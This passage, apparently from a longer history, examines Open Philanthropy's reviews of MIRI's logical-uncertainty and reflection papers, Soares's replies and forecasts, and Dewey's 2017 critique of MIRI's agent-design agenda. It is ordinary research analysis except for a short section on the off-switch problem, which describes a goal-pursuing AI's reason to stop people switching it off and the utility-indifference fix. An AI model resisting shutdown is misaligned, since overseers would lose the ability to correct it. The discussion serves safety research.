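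The reviewer also didn't see why these particular properties were the right ones, especially the condition about statements that imply one another. The reviewer added that the final probability of a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted might not be useful for anything, and that there was no obvious way to include what a reasoner already believed. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer had much the same reaction, and wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

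Soares directly answered only that remark from this review. He explained that MIRI deliberately looked for problems that did not suit the field's established methods. He did not reply to the objections about the choice of properties, prior beliefs or unprovable statements.

Soares did answer a similar complaint about speed from the other external reviewer, who pointed out that searching through all proofs becomes unmanageable long before it yields reasonable probabilities. He wrote that MIRI wanted an ideal theory of reasoning rather than practical algorithms, and that the theory should also cover mathematical statements and the outputs of programs. Solomonoff's ideal forecaster does not cover these, even though it is too powerful to run on any computer. Compared with that, Soares saw a "doubly exponential" algorithm as progress, mainly because it was "computable".

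This answers the complaint about speed, if one accepts the aim, but it does not help someone who has to stop early. An ideal theory of reasoning with limited time should cover what to believe when the time runs out, and inductive coherence constrains only what happens as the rounds go on forever.

The second external reviewer also wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares conceded that the paper had none and offered one about the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. If a method gives each of these infinitely many axioms an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself forever, which is zero. The method then cannot reason from the assumption that arithmetic is true. Soares said that Demski's method has this defect, and so does Solomonoff's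 when applied to logic in the most direct way. The example does show an advantage of the new algorithm, but a rather technical one, and it would not give the reviewer a sensible probability for a digit of pi.

The internal reviewer's main objection, headed "Perfection vs Safety", was that inductive coherence requires a system to eventually spot every pattern of a certain kind, but a system that misses patterns can still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. A system that satisfies the definition can also be dangerous when it has limited time, because the definition allows it to be certain of something it has not proved, provided it would correct the mistake after more computation.

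This reviewer thought that studying a real system would give stronger results more easily. One example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it estimates that it can win from one position, it should estimate the same for any position from which it can reach that one in a single move. Researchers could study how well its estimates follow this rule as they give it more computing power. The other example was Q-learning, a popular way to train a system by trial and error, which tends to overestimate the system's prospects. A newer version, double Q-learning, corrects this bias, and it had also improved the performance of modern systems. The reviewer regarded the work on double Q-learning as a model of good research in the area.

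Soares agreed that such work was worth doing, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. He accepted that insisting on perfection can get in the way of useful work, and described the paper as a simple mathematical model meant to fill a basic gap in the understanding of good reasoning. The reviewer had also considered the paper as a simple model, in which case its value would have to come from insights that carry over to other systems. They did not expect many, but thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. They rated the paper between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual".

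### Forecasting with ever longer delays

Inductive coherence doesn't account for the digits of pi coming up about equally often. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, addresses that side of the problem as a forecasting task. At each step a learner predicts the result of a computation, using advice from a pool of forecasters, and later sees the true result. Researchers usually measure success by *regret*, the learner's total error minus that of the forecaster who was best in hindsight, and want the regret per step to shrink to zero. In MIRI's version the computations keep getting bigger, so the results take longer and longer to arrive.

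One external reviewer gave a short argument that no learner can succeed in general. If the result of prediction *n* arrives exp(*n*) steps after the prediction, the learner has seen only about log *T* results by step *T*. That is 6 results after 1,000 steps and 13 after a million, far too few to identify the best forecaster.

Existing guarantees are no help with delays like these. Quanrud and Khashabi proved in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that two standard algorithms have regret of order √*D*, where *D* is the sum of all the delays. In the ordinary case *D* equals the number of steps, *T*, so the regret per step is about 1/√*T*, which shrinks to zero as *T* grows. If the delays grow like exp(*n*), √*D* soon exceeds the largest error the learner could make in *T* steps, so the guarantee is empty.

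MIRI's paper contains a subtler example. In a simplified version, one toss of a fair coin decides the results of the first 10 predictions, a second toss the next 100, and a third the next 1,000. The learner sees the results only at the end of each run of predictions. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of heads, which is the best anyone can do before a toss. A second is always certain of heads, and a third is always certain of tails. With squared error, the 50% forecaster loses 0.25 on every prediction, while the others lose 0 when they are right and 1 when they are wrong.

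If the third toss lands heads, then after 1,110 steps the forecaster who always predicts heads has a total error of at most 110, and the 50% forecaster has 277.5. A learner who follows the forecaster with the lowest total error so far will predict heads for the next 10,000 steps, with a 50% chance of being wrong on all of them.

MIRI's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this problem by ignoring most of the evidence. To compare two forecasters, it scores one prediction on which they differ and waits for the result before scoring another, so each toss counts only once. Compared with the 50% forecaster, the one that always predicts heads gains 0.25 when the coin lands heads and loses 0.75 when it lands tails. That forecaster falls behind by 0.25 per toss on average, so EvOp eventually stops following it.

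To prove that EvOp works, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had to assume that the pool contains a *Bayes-optimal* forecaster, one whose every prediction has the lowest expected error achievable from the results seen so far. They also needed a measure of error that penalises any lasting disagreement with the best prediction. Squared error does this, because a forecaster who predicts *p* + *d* when the best prediction is *p* has an expected error *d*² higher. Under these assumptions, the gap between EvOp's error and the Bayes-optimal forecaster's shrinks to zero.

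The guarantee is asymptotic, and EvOp may score extremely few predictions along the way. If each result *n* arrives at about step 10ⁿ, EvOp scores prediction 1, then prediction 10, then prediction 10¹⁰, and after that one numbered 10 to the power 10¹⁰. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that "weak" is an understatement for their bounds on how long EvOp takes. The theorem also applies only to results generated at random, whereas the outputs of real computations are fixed. They left extending it to fixed outputs as an open problem.

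#### The gaps in the proof

The external reviewer who raised the exp(*n*) argument also found that the proof did not establish the result. The problem was in Lemma 7, which must show that a Bayes-optimal forecaster's score against its rivals can never get very bad. The proof treats the scored predictions as a series of fair bets, in which the expected surprise is zero given what the learner knows at the time. But the definitions used the total number of predictions EvOp would ever score, which depends on the future. That number could reveal something about the current bet's outcome, so the bet might not be fair.

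The proof also took an inequality that holds for any fixed number and applied it to a random one. For example, a random total might rarely reach some large fixed number *M*, but if *M* is the total itself, the total reaches it every time. The proof also assumed without argument that the sequence of bets was a Markov chain, in which what happens next depends only on the current state. The next lemma had similar faults. The reviewer suspected that MIRI could repair everything "with considerable effort" and suggested a way to handle the random number.

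Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote errata to confirm that the definitions used only earlier observations and that the sequence was a Markov chain, and MIRI added the clarifications to the paper. In the revised version, each state records which prediction EvOp is scoring. The results already seen determine this, so the state uses no information from the future.

The revision uses the reviewer's idea to handle the random number of scored predictions. For each *t*, the chance of a score at least as bad as Λ after exactly *t* scored predictions is at most e^(−*b*(Λ + *ct*)), where *b* and *c* are fixed positive numbers. Adding these bounds over every *t* gives a geometric series equal to e^(−*b*Λ)/(1 − e^(−*bc*)), which shrinks to zero as Λ grows, as the lemma requires.

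The reviewer was right that the version MIRI sent did not prove its main result. But the theorem held once the proof was repaired, and the repairs were shorter than the reviewer had feared.

#### Would a standard method have done as well?

The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not tried the simplest method, *exponentially weighted averaging*. The learner averages the forecasts, weighting each forecaster in proportion to e^(−*ηL*), where *L* is the forecaster's total error and *η* controls how quickly the weight falls as *L* grows. According to Soares, MIRI had designed the coin example specifically to defeat this method. With *η* = 0.1 in the version above, the forecaster who always predicts heads outweighs the 50% forecaster by about 19 million to one just before the fourth toss. Soares added that making old errors count for less does not solve the problem, as the paper explains.

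The other external reviewer doubted the example because, averaged over all the ways the coins could land, the 50% forecaster has no regret compared with either rival, so the usual definition of regret might be good enough. That is true of the 50% forecaster, but weighted averaging still fails. A learner who is nearly certain of heads before a fair toss has an expected error of about 0.5 per step, compared with 0.25 for the 50% forecaster, and this happens again in every run. Soares was right about weighted averaging, but it was reasonable for the reviewer to want the paper to explain why this obvious method fails.

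MIRI had also overlooked some earlier research. The first reviewer pointed out that a 2013 result by Pooria Joulani and others already allowed unbounded delays, as long as they grow more slowly than time, and that MIRI had missed Quanrud and Khashabi's paper altogether, which the revised version cites. The second reviewer knew of no other work on unbounded delays and called the setting "far too general" for useful theory. This was too strong a verdict on unbounded delays in general, since *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can adjust its learning rate to cope with them. But its estimates include a term for feedback that has not yet arrived, and in MIRI's setting nearly all the feedback can be outstanding.

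#### A day or two, or a month or two

The two external reviewers disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert, such as a postdoc or junior professor, would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof.

The longer estimate is more believable. The reviewer who gave the shorter one said that MIRI had shown only that the algorithm finishes in finite time. But the main theorem is about how good EvOp's predictions become, and the proof that each step finishes takes a single paragraph. The other reviewer had checked the argument closely enough to find its mistakes. Three MIRI researchers had made them, which suggests that the details were not trivial. Even so, a month or two is a short time for a paper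 that MIRI had chosen as one of its best recent results.

Soares did not contest the low estimate, and wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that contained it. He also wrote that the algorithm was easy to come up with. Elsewhere he called the result "less trivial" than the other reviewer had recognised, because EvOp can handle cases that standard methods cannot, such as the coin example.

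#### Whether the assumption gives the answer away

The internal reviewer thought the result depended mostly on the Bayes-optimal assumption. Predicting long computations is hard mainly because the learner has seen the results only of short ones, which may be different. If the pool already contains a forecaster that is optimal for both, the learner can find it using the short ones alone. The reviewer considered this obvious at a high level and did not think it addressed that difficulty. They found logical uncertainty interesting and were glad someone was studying it, but rated the paper "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance". Their list of better approaches, which they called a very biased sample, included work by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four advisers.

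Soares defended the assumption as necessary for an unusually ambitious goal. MIRI wanted a learner that observes the results of all possible programs as they finish and learns to predict whichever ones are predictable. He admitted that the setup was weird and that strong assumptions were part of what made any guarantee possible. That explains why MIRI needed the assumption, but the reviewer's objection still holds, because the theorem guarantees nothing for a learner whose pool contains good forecasters but no optimal one. The paper lists this as an open problem.

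One external reviewer found the approach close to self-defeating because it used infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computation to answer a question that arises because computing power is limited. Soares did not respond to this directly, though his defence of inductive coherence as an ideal theory would also apply here.

He replied more specifically to the internal reviewer's doubt that logical uncertainty would help with reasoning about actions one does not take. To compare its options in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, a deterministic program needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements about its own output, at least one of which is false. This connects logical uncertainty to MIRI's work on decision theory, but it does not show that either of these two papers supplies the probabilities.

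In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares had called the two papers perhaps MIRI's most significant results of the past year. He named combining their methods as the remaining problem, and *Logical Induction* (2016) later took it up. The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* thought the difficulty of reconciling the two papers might be more interesting than the paper itself.

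### Which complaints MIRI answered

Of the three papers, the reviewers questioned the correctness of only *Asymptotic Convergence*. MIRI answered the detailed complaints with the errata and the revised proof.

There was little dispute about how difficult the work was. For the two papers on logical uncertainty, Soares challenged only a few details, such as whether weighted averaging would have worked. The external reviewer estimated that the reflection paper was much harder to produce, but it still lacked a case study and a proof checker.

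The papers' relevance is harder to settle because the two sides agreed on so many of the facts. Soares accepted that practical AI would not run on logic, that the algorithms were useless in practice, and that people would probably build advanced AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He disagreed about how dangerous that would be. He did not answer the more specific objection that a guarantee about behavior in the limit gives no assurance about a system that has to act after a fixed amount of computation. That objection applies to both papers on logical uncertainty but not to the one on reflection, whose result holds for any given number of updates. But the internal reviewer who was most impressed by the reflection paper still rated it less promising than usual, because they did not expect AI systems to have the problem it solves.

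## MIRI's defence and its predictions of the reviews

Soares could concede so many of the reviewers' points because MIRI did not think its work should be judged by how difficult or practical its results were. MIRI had taken this position before it saw the reviews. Yudkowsky had explained in an email how he would recognise progress in AI safety, and MIRI shared parts of it with Open Philanthropy. Soares had also sent Beckstead his estimates of how the reviewers would react. He later published both documents with his replies.

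### Why useful results might look easy

Yudkowsky thought progress at this stage mainly meant clarifying concepts. His example was the off switch. A system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, but many people get no further than joking about how dangerous it would be to hold the switch. The next step is to state the problem precisely enough that everyone can see it is unsolved. After that, someone has to solve it for a system with unlimited computing power and, much later, for whatever machine learning methods are in use.

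The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed a solution called utility indifference. Suppose a system expects to score 100 points if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. A bonus of 100 points for being switched off would remove its reason to resist. One difficulty is that a system with no preference about the switch has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky wrote that he and Fallenstein had found the original proposal completely failed. He still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student who has seen it knows there is a problem to solve before building anything.

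He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." When MIRI's own solutions looked hard, he saw it as a sign that its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject that still confused them.

If Yudkowsky was right, the reviewer who thought a graduate student could derive the main results of *Asymptotic Convergence* in a day or two judged the paper by the wrong standard. Soares made a similar argument that autumn. He said the proof had taken less than a week, and that the impressive part was that Garrabrant had noticed a deep failure in AIXI and identified an ability it might lack.

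But trivial ideas look simple too, which weakens this argument. Yudkowsky's email also suggests a better test, which is whether a paper states a problem so clearly that people can see it is open. He thought most of the benefit came from doing this. The two papers on logical uncertainty did poorly on that test. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* could not see why its conditions were the right ones to study, and one external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought the paper did not explain very well why it used its setting. Both reviewers were experts who had read the papers closely.

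### An ideal reasoner first

MIRI started from problems that unlimited computing power would not solve, like the diamond-making program. It left other AI researchers to make existing theoretical solutions practical. It kept a problem only if mathematicians could make progress on it now, ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it, and people could not safely leave it to an AI system. The last condition favoured research on reasoning, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one.

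MIRI compared the theory it wanted to probability theory. Researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without probability theory, but they would have lacked concepts that help them find faults. One is the *prior*, the probability a system gives to a hypothesis before it sees any evidence. Evidence multiplies this probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero however much evidence supports it. Someone who knows this can look for things a system will never learn. MIRI thought similarly large pieces of theory were still missing.

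Logical uncertainty was one of them. Soares described the whole problem of AI as finding an action *a* that makes *f*(*a*) large, where *f*(*a*) measures how good the world would be if the system took that action. Even if the definition of *f* determines all its values, the system cannot calculate them all, so it needs a sound way to guess. It also needs a decision theory to define *f*, because *f* has to cover actions that the system will not take. Soares worried that nobody knew how to do either, even in principle.

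The internal reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* added an argument in MIRI's favour after talking to the other reviewers. A learner that considers only a narrow range of models may leave out the correct one, which causes errors that are hard to analyse. A much wider range might include it, but the learner then has too little computing power to search the range properly and must take shortcuts, which undermine most of the guarantees. A theory of logical uncertainty might restore some of them. The reviewer still preferred to assume that designers would get the model wrong in some way, and to build systems that could withstand the mistake. They thought this apparently small difference would lead to a rather different research agenda.

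Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers mostly chose their work by trying to design an aligned system in theory, noticing where the theory failed, and following that "loose thread", rather than by imagining a disaster and working backwards. One such thread was the paradoxes of self-reference, which he hoped would reveal a deeper gap in the understanding of reasoning. In their early talks, Dewey had asked what specific failures would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares later regretted trying to answer, and wished he had said that he thought such questions were a poor way to identify useful research.

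MIRI preferred problems that did not suit computer science's usual methods partly because Soares hoped some of them would be deep but not especially hard. One of his examples was Critch's work on cooperation between programs, which uses Löb's theorem in game theory.

In the basic version, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Both end up cooperating, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The programs' logic can prove this conditional statement. Löb's theorem, which causes trouble for a system trying to trust itself, helps here, because it implies that the logic can also prove P. Both programs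 therefore find a proof of P and cooperate. A program that always defects cannot exploit them, because a sound logic will never prove that it cooperates. Critch extended this result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Soares guessed that two beliefs accounted for most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He thought that aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder than the advisers expected. He also thought that basic research had a better chance than they believed of changing which kind of transformative AI comes first. He had in mind a change comparable to the field's shift from expert systems, which follow handwritten rules, to deep learning.

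MIRI's case depends heavily on both beliefs. If developers can make a trained system safe by testing and correcting it, they can manage without the theory. If they can't, but basic research won't affect what they build, the theory helps only insofar as it applies to the systems they build. An adviser could therefore share MIRI's fears and still prefer to study neural networks.

Soares acknowledged that people also disagreed about whether MIRI's approach could cause such a shift, and about how well MIRI was carrying it out. The reviews are useful evidence about how well MIRI was doing the work, but much weaker evidence about how hard alignment is or how far a small institute can redirect a field.

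### How the forecasts turned out

Beckstead had asked Soares for the probability that a reviewer would consider each paper "good", "bad" or "meh", or would not know what to make of it. Soares divided his probabilities among the first three answers and warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers. The table compares his forecasts for the external reviewers with the five external reviews that Open Philanthropy published.

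| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Published external reviews | Probability he had given each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Meh, meh | 60%, 60% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Bad, bad | 35%, 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | None | n/a |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good | 10% |

The reviewers did not use these labels, so sorting the reviews takes some judgement, but three are easy to place. The reviewer of the reflection paper called its results "an important milestone" and the writing exceptionally good. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was "not extremely impressed" but acknowledged that others might feel differently. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought it added very little to existing knowledge and would not lead to significant future work.

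The other two are less clear. "Meh" fits the first review of *Inductive Coherence* better than "bad". The reviewer listed five objections and did not find the results particularly interesting, but thought the theorems seemed correct, the writing was clear and the general area was exciting. The review that found the gaps in *Asymptotic Convergence* is probably "bad", because the reviewer said the paper does not establish its results. Someone could still call it "meh", since the reviewer accepted that the main result was new and thought the proof could be repaired.

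With this sorting, the outcome Soares thought most likely occurred for two of the five reviews. If the reviews are treated as independent, he gave this set of outcomes a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.1, or about 0.44%. Guessing, with a one-in-three chance for each label, would have given it 0.41%, so his forecasts did barely better. This is mainly because he gave the reflection paper's outcome a probability of only 0.1. Without that paper, the figures are 4.4% for Soares and 1.2% for guessing.

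The result also depends on how the two unclear reviews are classified. If the harsher review of *Inductive Coherence* counts as "bad", he did worse than the guesser, and if the review that found the gaps counts as "meh", he did clearly better. Five reviews are too few to say much about his skill as a forecaster.

He did better at predicting the overall mix of reviews. His probabilities implied that about 0.7 of the five reviews would be good, 3 meh and 1.3 bad, and the actual numbers were 1, 2 and 2. But he did not predict which paper the reviewers would like. He was "highly uncertain" about *Optimal Predictors*, and Open Philanthropy later described that paper's reviews, none of which are public, as very mixed.

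Soares remembered the reflection paper as leaving out its AI motivation entirely, and expected most external reviewers not to understand it. He thought a few might object that Gödel had proved the project impossible. But the operating system example gave the reviewer a clear reason to care, and Open Philanthropy had gone to some trouble to find a reviewer with the right background. Soares may have been picturing a more typical academic.

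The proof gaps also surprised him. He had written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect or found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. If anything, he thought reviewers might wrongly suspect errors in the reflection paper. The theorem held up, so he was right about the result, but he had co-authored the paper without noticing that its proof was incomplete. Neither Yudkowsky's argument about simple ideas nor the aim of studying an ideal reasoner excuses the gaps, because a theory meant to make reasoning reliable needs correct proofs.

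Soares's predictions about what the reviewers would say were more accurate. He had given a high probability to complaints that *Asymptotic Convergence* failed to use obvious simplifications from its field, and an external and an internal reviewer made complaints of this kind. He thought the internal reviewers' most likely rating of how much the work would help with AI risk was "bad" for both *Inductive Coherence* (45%) and the reflection paper (55%). Three of the four published internal reviews rated the work at or near "less promising than usual", and the fourth, on the reflection paper, rated it "fairly typical".

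He overestimated how much progress the advisers would see on MIRI's own terms. He thought the most likely verdict on *Inductive Coherence* was "good", at 45%, but according to the one published internal review, the paper did little to address the problem of faulty reasoning.

In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) wrote that the content of the reviews mostly matched Soares's predictions, though he had held them with low confidence. This is a fair description of the reviewers' tone and complaints, but MIRI did not mention the two outcomes Soares had considered unlikely, which were the praise for the reflection paper and the gaps in the proof.

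#### The paper Open Philanthropy did not review

Soares thought the paper on the "grain of truth" problem would have done better. An agent that predicts its rivals by considering every strategy in some large set can succeed only if the set contains the strategies they use. But an agent that reasons about a set of strategies is usually following a more complicated strategy than any in the set, so two such agents will each leave out the other's strategy. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein described a large set that does contain the strategies of agents that reason about it this way.

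Soares put the chance of a "good" external review for this paper at 40% or more, and thought it would impress reviewers more than the reflection paper or *Optimal Predictors* would. Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a peer-reviewed conference, accepted the paper in 2016, which gives his view some support. But he had badly underrated the reflection paper, so his predictions of what reviewers would like were not very reliable.

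### Did the reviewers judge the theory or only the theorems?

In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (November 2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt called the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He found it plausible that the work matched the output of some of the most talented mathematics PhD students at Oxford, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also thought it valuable to state a problem technically for the first time, even if the solution turns out to be easy. He thought the funder's point about supervision might be confused, because it is much easier to make quick progress filling in the details of an established field than laying the foundations of a new one.

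Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, denied in the discussion that the reviewers had judged MIRI by the number of papers it wrote. Cotton-Barratt replied that he cared about MIRI's "theory-building rather than their theorem-proving", and suspected that the funder had mainly assessed how impressive the theorems were.

Steinhardt said that he and at least some of the other reviewers cared a lot about theory-building. He cited the external reviewer who had asked why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and a reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* who doubted that the main theorem meant what MIRI said it did. The second reviewer asked why the delays should matter in the long run if the learner is predicting only one type of computation, and said that if there are several types, the learner needs some information about which one it is facing. These questions are about the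 definitions, and a reviewer could ask them no matter how hard the proofs were. Steinhardt added that nobody can assess a definition separately from the theory people can build on it.

Cotton-Barratt accepted that he "hadn't quite done [his] homework" and that the review had been significantly concerned with theory-building. The questionnaires also support Steinhardt, since Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewers how significant the results were and whether the methods seemed likely to be fruitful. But nobody asked them about what Soares found most interesting, the conflict between the two papers' methods.

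The remaining disagreement was about how to interpret unclear work. Cotton-Barratt thought MIRI might be building something useful and explaining it badly, or might not be building anything useful, and he gave it the benefit of the doubt. He thought Open Philanthropy was more sceptical because, in its view, if MIRI could not clearly express the work's value, there might not be much value in it.

He had personal evidence for both readings. MIRI's researchers had failed to explain some of their choices to him, which made him less confident in those choices, because natural and correct ideas tend to have good explanations. But they had also tried for over a year to convey one idea to him before they succeeded. He had thought decision theory was pretty irrelevant to AI safety, but now saw ways it could matter.

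### What could have counted against the agenda

Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's warning that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, probably whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, a lukewarm review is only weak evidence against progress. Soares gave *Asymptotic Convergence* a 92% chance of a verdict below "good". Suppose that figure is correct if the paper represented real progress. Even if a worthless paper were certain to get such a verdict, someone who began with a 50% belief in the progress should still be at about 48% after one unimpressed review. For *Inductive Coherence*, with a figure of 80%, the belief could fall only to 44%.

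This defence is a reason to give less weight to the reviewers' verdict, but not to their reasons, which readers can check for themselves. Predicting the reviews does not fix a gap in a proof, or answer the objection that a guarantee about the limit does not help someone who must act soon. An external reviewer also saw the merits of the reflection paper from the text, which weakens the claim that outsiders cannot appreciate MIRI's work without long conversations. That paper was closer to an established field, though, so the reviewer had less to learn about why the problem was interesting.

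MIRI predicted the poor reception in advance, so its explanation was not an excuse made up afterwards. But a critic who thought the agenda worthless could have made much the same forecasts, so they do not show that MIRI's explanation was correct.

The reviewers had not seen the two papers as important steps. MIRI said this might be because its exposition was weak or because the importance of the results was inherently hard to judge from the papers alone. In MIRI's fundraising thread, Lewis preferred the simpler explanation that MIRI was pursuing the wrong problems or not doing much good research. He thought blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

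Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member who had worked there from 2008 to 2012, offered a more general defence under Cotton-Barratt's post. She described research as moving from a vague idea in one person's mind, to an intuition that a few colleagues share, to work that many people in a field read without agreeing on its value, and finally to work the field accepts. She took from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn the idea that young fields have no accepted work, and thought AI safety was still such a field. She argued that outsiders' evaluations are unreliable in such fields, and that researchers do better with secure funding and the freedom to follow their own judgement.

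Salamon's account explains why good work might fail to impress reviewers, but she also says that a good deal of work turns out to be a mirage at every stage. Her account gives a funder little help in telling good work from mirages. She did agree that researchers should put a significant share of their effort into explaining the work they had already chosen, but she was more doubtful about choosing projects because they would be easy to explain.

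Cotton-Barratt suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explaining its foundations, and that it sometimes wrote to persuade readers when it should have shown how the work might or might not apply. If an assumption rested on a "slightly incoherent intuition", he wanted MIRI to say so. Another commenter had left a MIRI workshop with an idea that he could describe at a party but could not write up, and he thought much of MIRI's knowledge was folklore of this kind. A reviewer would find such knowledge very hard to credit, even if it were sound.

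Soares did name evidence that could count against MIRI. He hoped its mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge objectively as it built up a record of solving its problems or failing to solve them. He set no deadline, however, and the record would measure only MIRI's progress on its own agenda. MIRI could solve every problem on the list without addressing the advisers' main doubt, because they generally did not think the solutions would be crucial for making AI safe.

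## Daniel Dewey's 2017 case against the agenda and MIRI's reply

In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it would later explain its doubts about MIRI's research in more detail. Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, did so by early July 2017 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. The post gave his own views rather than the organisation's. His colleagues, the technical advisers and MIRI staff had commented on an earlier version, and often disagreed with it. He thought parts of the post were very likely mistaken, though he could not tell which, and he preferred publishing an imperfect version to revising it in private.

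Dewey's post covers only highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which he understood as an attempt to describe basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Together, the finished descriptions would describe a whole AI system pursuing a goal in the world, perhaps as a corrected version of AIXI, regardless of how much computing power it would need. Ideally, they would come with an explanation of why no other description would work.

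### The argument Dewey thought MIRI was making

Dewey had often come away from his talks with MIRI without a clear answer as to why it considered HRAD so important. He and his colleagues tried to write down detailed versions of the argument, but these did not capture MIRI's views well and did not persuade them either. He fell back on a simpler version that he and Karnofsky had worded:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once these become capable enough.
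2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers who lack such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, so they should start by working one out.

In Dewey's version of the argument, the theory is meant to protect against "unknown unknowns", problems nobody has thought of, so the argument does not depend on any particular way that an AI system might fail. He compared HRAD to basic science, where people study something because it confuses them and often discover things nobody could have predicted. His examples included Einstein's physics and Turing's work on computation.

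Dewey agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, for most or all of MIRI's reasons, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD was likely to provide one.

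MIRI's confidence also influenced Dewey. He considered its researchers thoughtful and thought they had a good record on the risks of AI, so he believed a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was would be too low.

### No record of fixing real systems

Dewey described the goal of HRAD as a "complete axiomatic" account of reasoning. By this he meant a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, with the axioms chosen because they or their consequences are desirable in themselves. One such axiom is that the probabilities of all possible values of a digit must add up to 1.

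Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were very close to what MIRI wanted, but did not seem to have been useful for real systems. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought a theory of logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but he understood MIRI to be claiming a much stronger benefit.

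Even a finished theory might not apply. Following it exactly could take too much computing power, and an approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The theory's concepts might also not fit the system. Dewey's example was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. In principle, it may be possible to describe a network learning to predict the next item as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. But Solomonoff's forecaster keeps a weighted list of programs and the network does not, so the description might be of very little help to an engineer trying to understand why the network makes a particular mistake.

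Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25%. Much of that came from the possibility that those systems would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. He conceded that the lack of successful examples might only mean that too few people had tried, and said serious attempts to apply the theory to AI systems were most likely to raise his estimate.

In the comments, Dewey suggested starting with AlphaGo, as an internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had the year before. He saw AlphaGo's estimates of who will win as a practical case of logical uncertainty, and wondered whether HRAD could help explain how such systems might fail.

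Another commenter questioned whether the theory had to be complete, and thought HRAD might help in a limited way, as temporal logics do for programs that run several processes at once. Such programs are hard to get right because two processes may change the same data at the same time, or each may wait forever for the other. Engineers developed temporal logics to state exactly what they want, such as "a process that asks for a file will eventually get it". These logics don't address a program's speed or appearance, but they make one difficult part of the design much easier.

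Dewey called the comparison interesting but did not pursue it. It weakens his objection because it shows that a partial theory can be useful. But engineers write the rules for sharing data and can check them against the logic. Nobody writes out a trained network's reasoning, so it is less clear what they would check.

### Few researchers took it up

Dewey's second reason for doubt was that HRAD had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. His main evidence was the 2016 review, especially the opinions of the technical advisers, whom he considered among the best-qualified outsiders to judge MIRI's work. He thought a fair number of AI researchers should recognise good basic science about AI even if its style was unfamiliar. He also expected them to be more interested in a theory that applied to the systems they were building.

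MIRI worked outside academia and did not write like academics, which could explain some of the indifference. Dewey thought it could not explain all of it, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and some had been impressed by the paper about reflection. He would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews if they had been reacting to MIRI's writing style or outsider status.

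He also pointed out that researchers had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed. Researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group associated with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, were publishing papers on how to specify what people value and on *corrigibility*, a system's tendency to let people correct it. This is better evidence than the reviews, because these topics came from the same unconventional organisation and still found supporters. It is not conclusive, because the topics may have been easier to fit into existing research.

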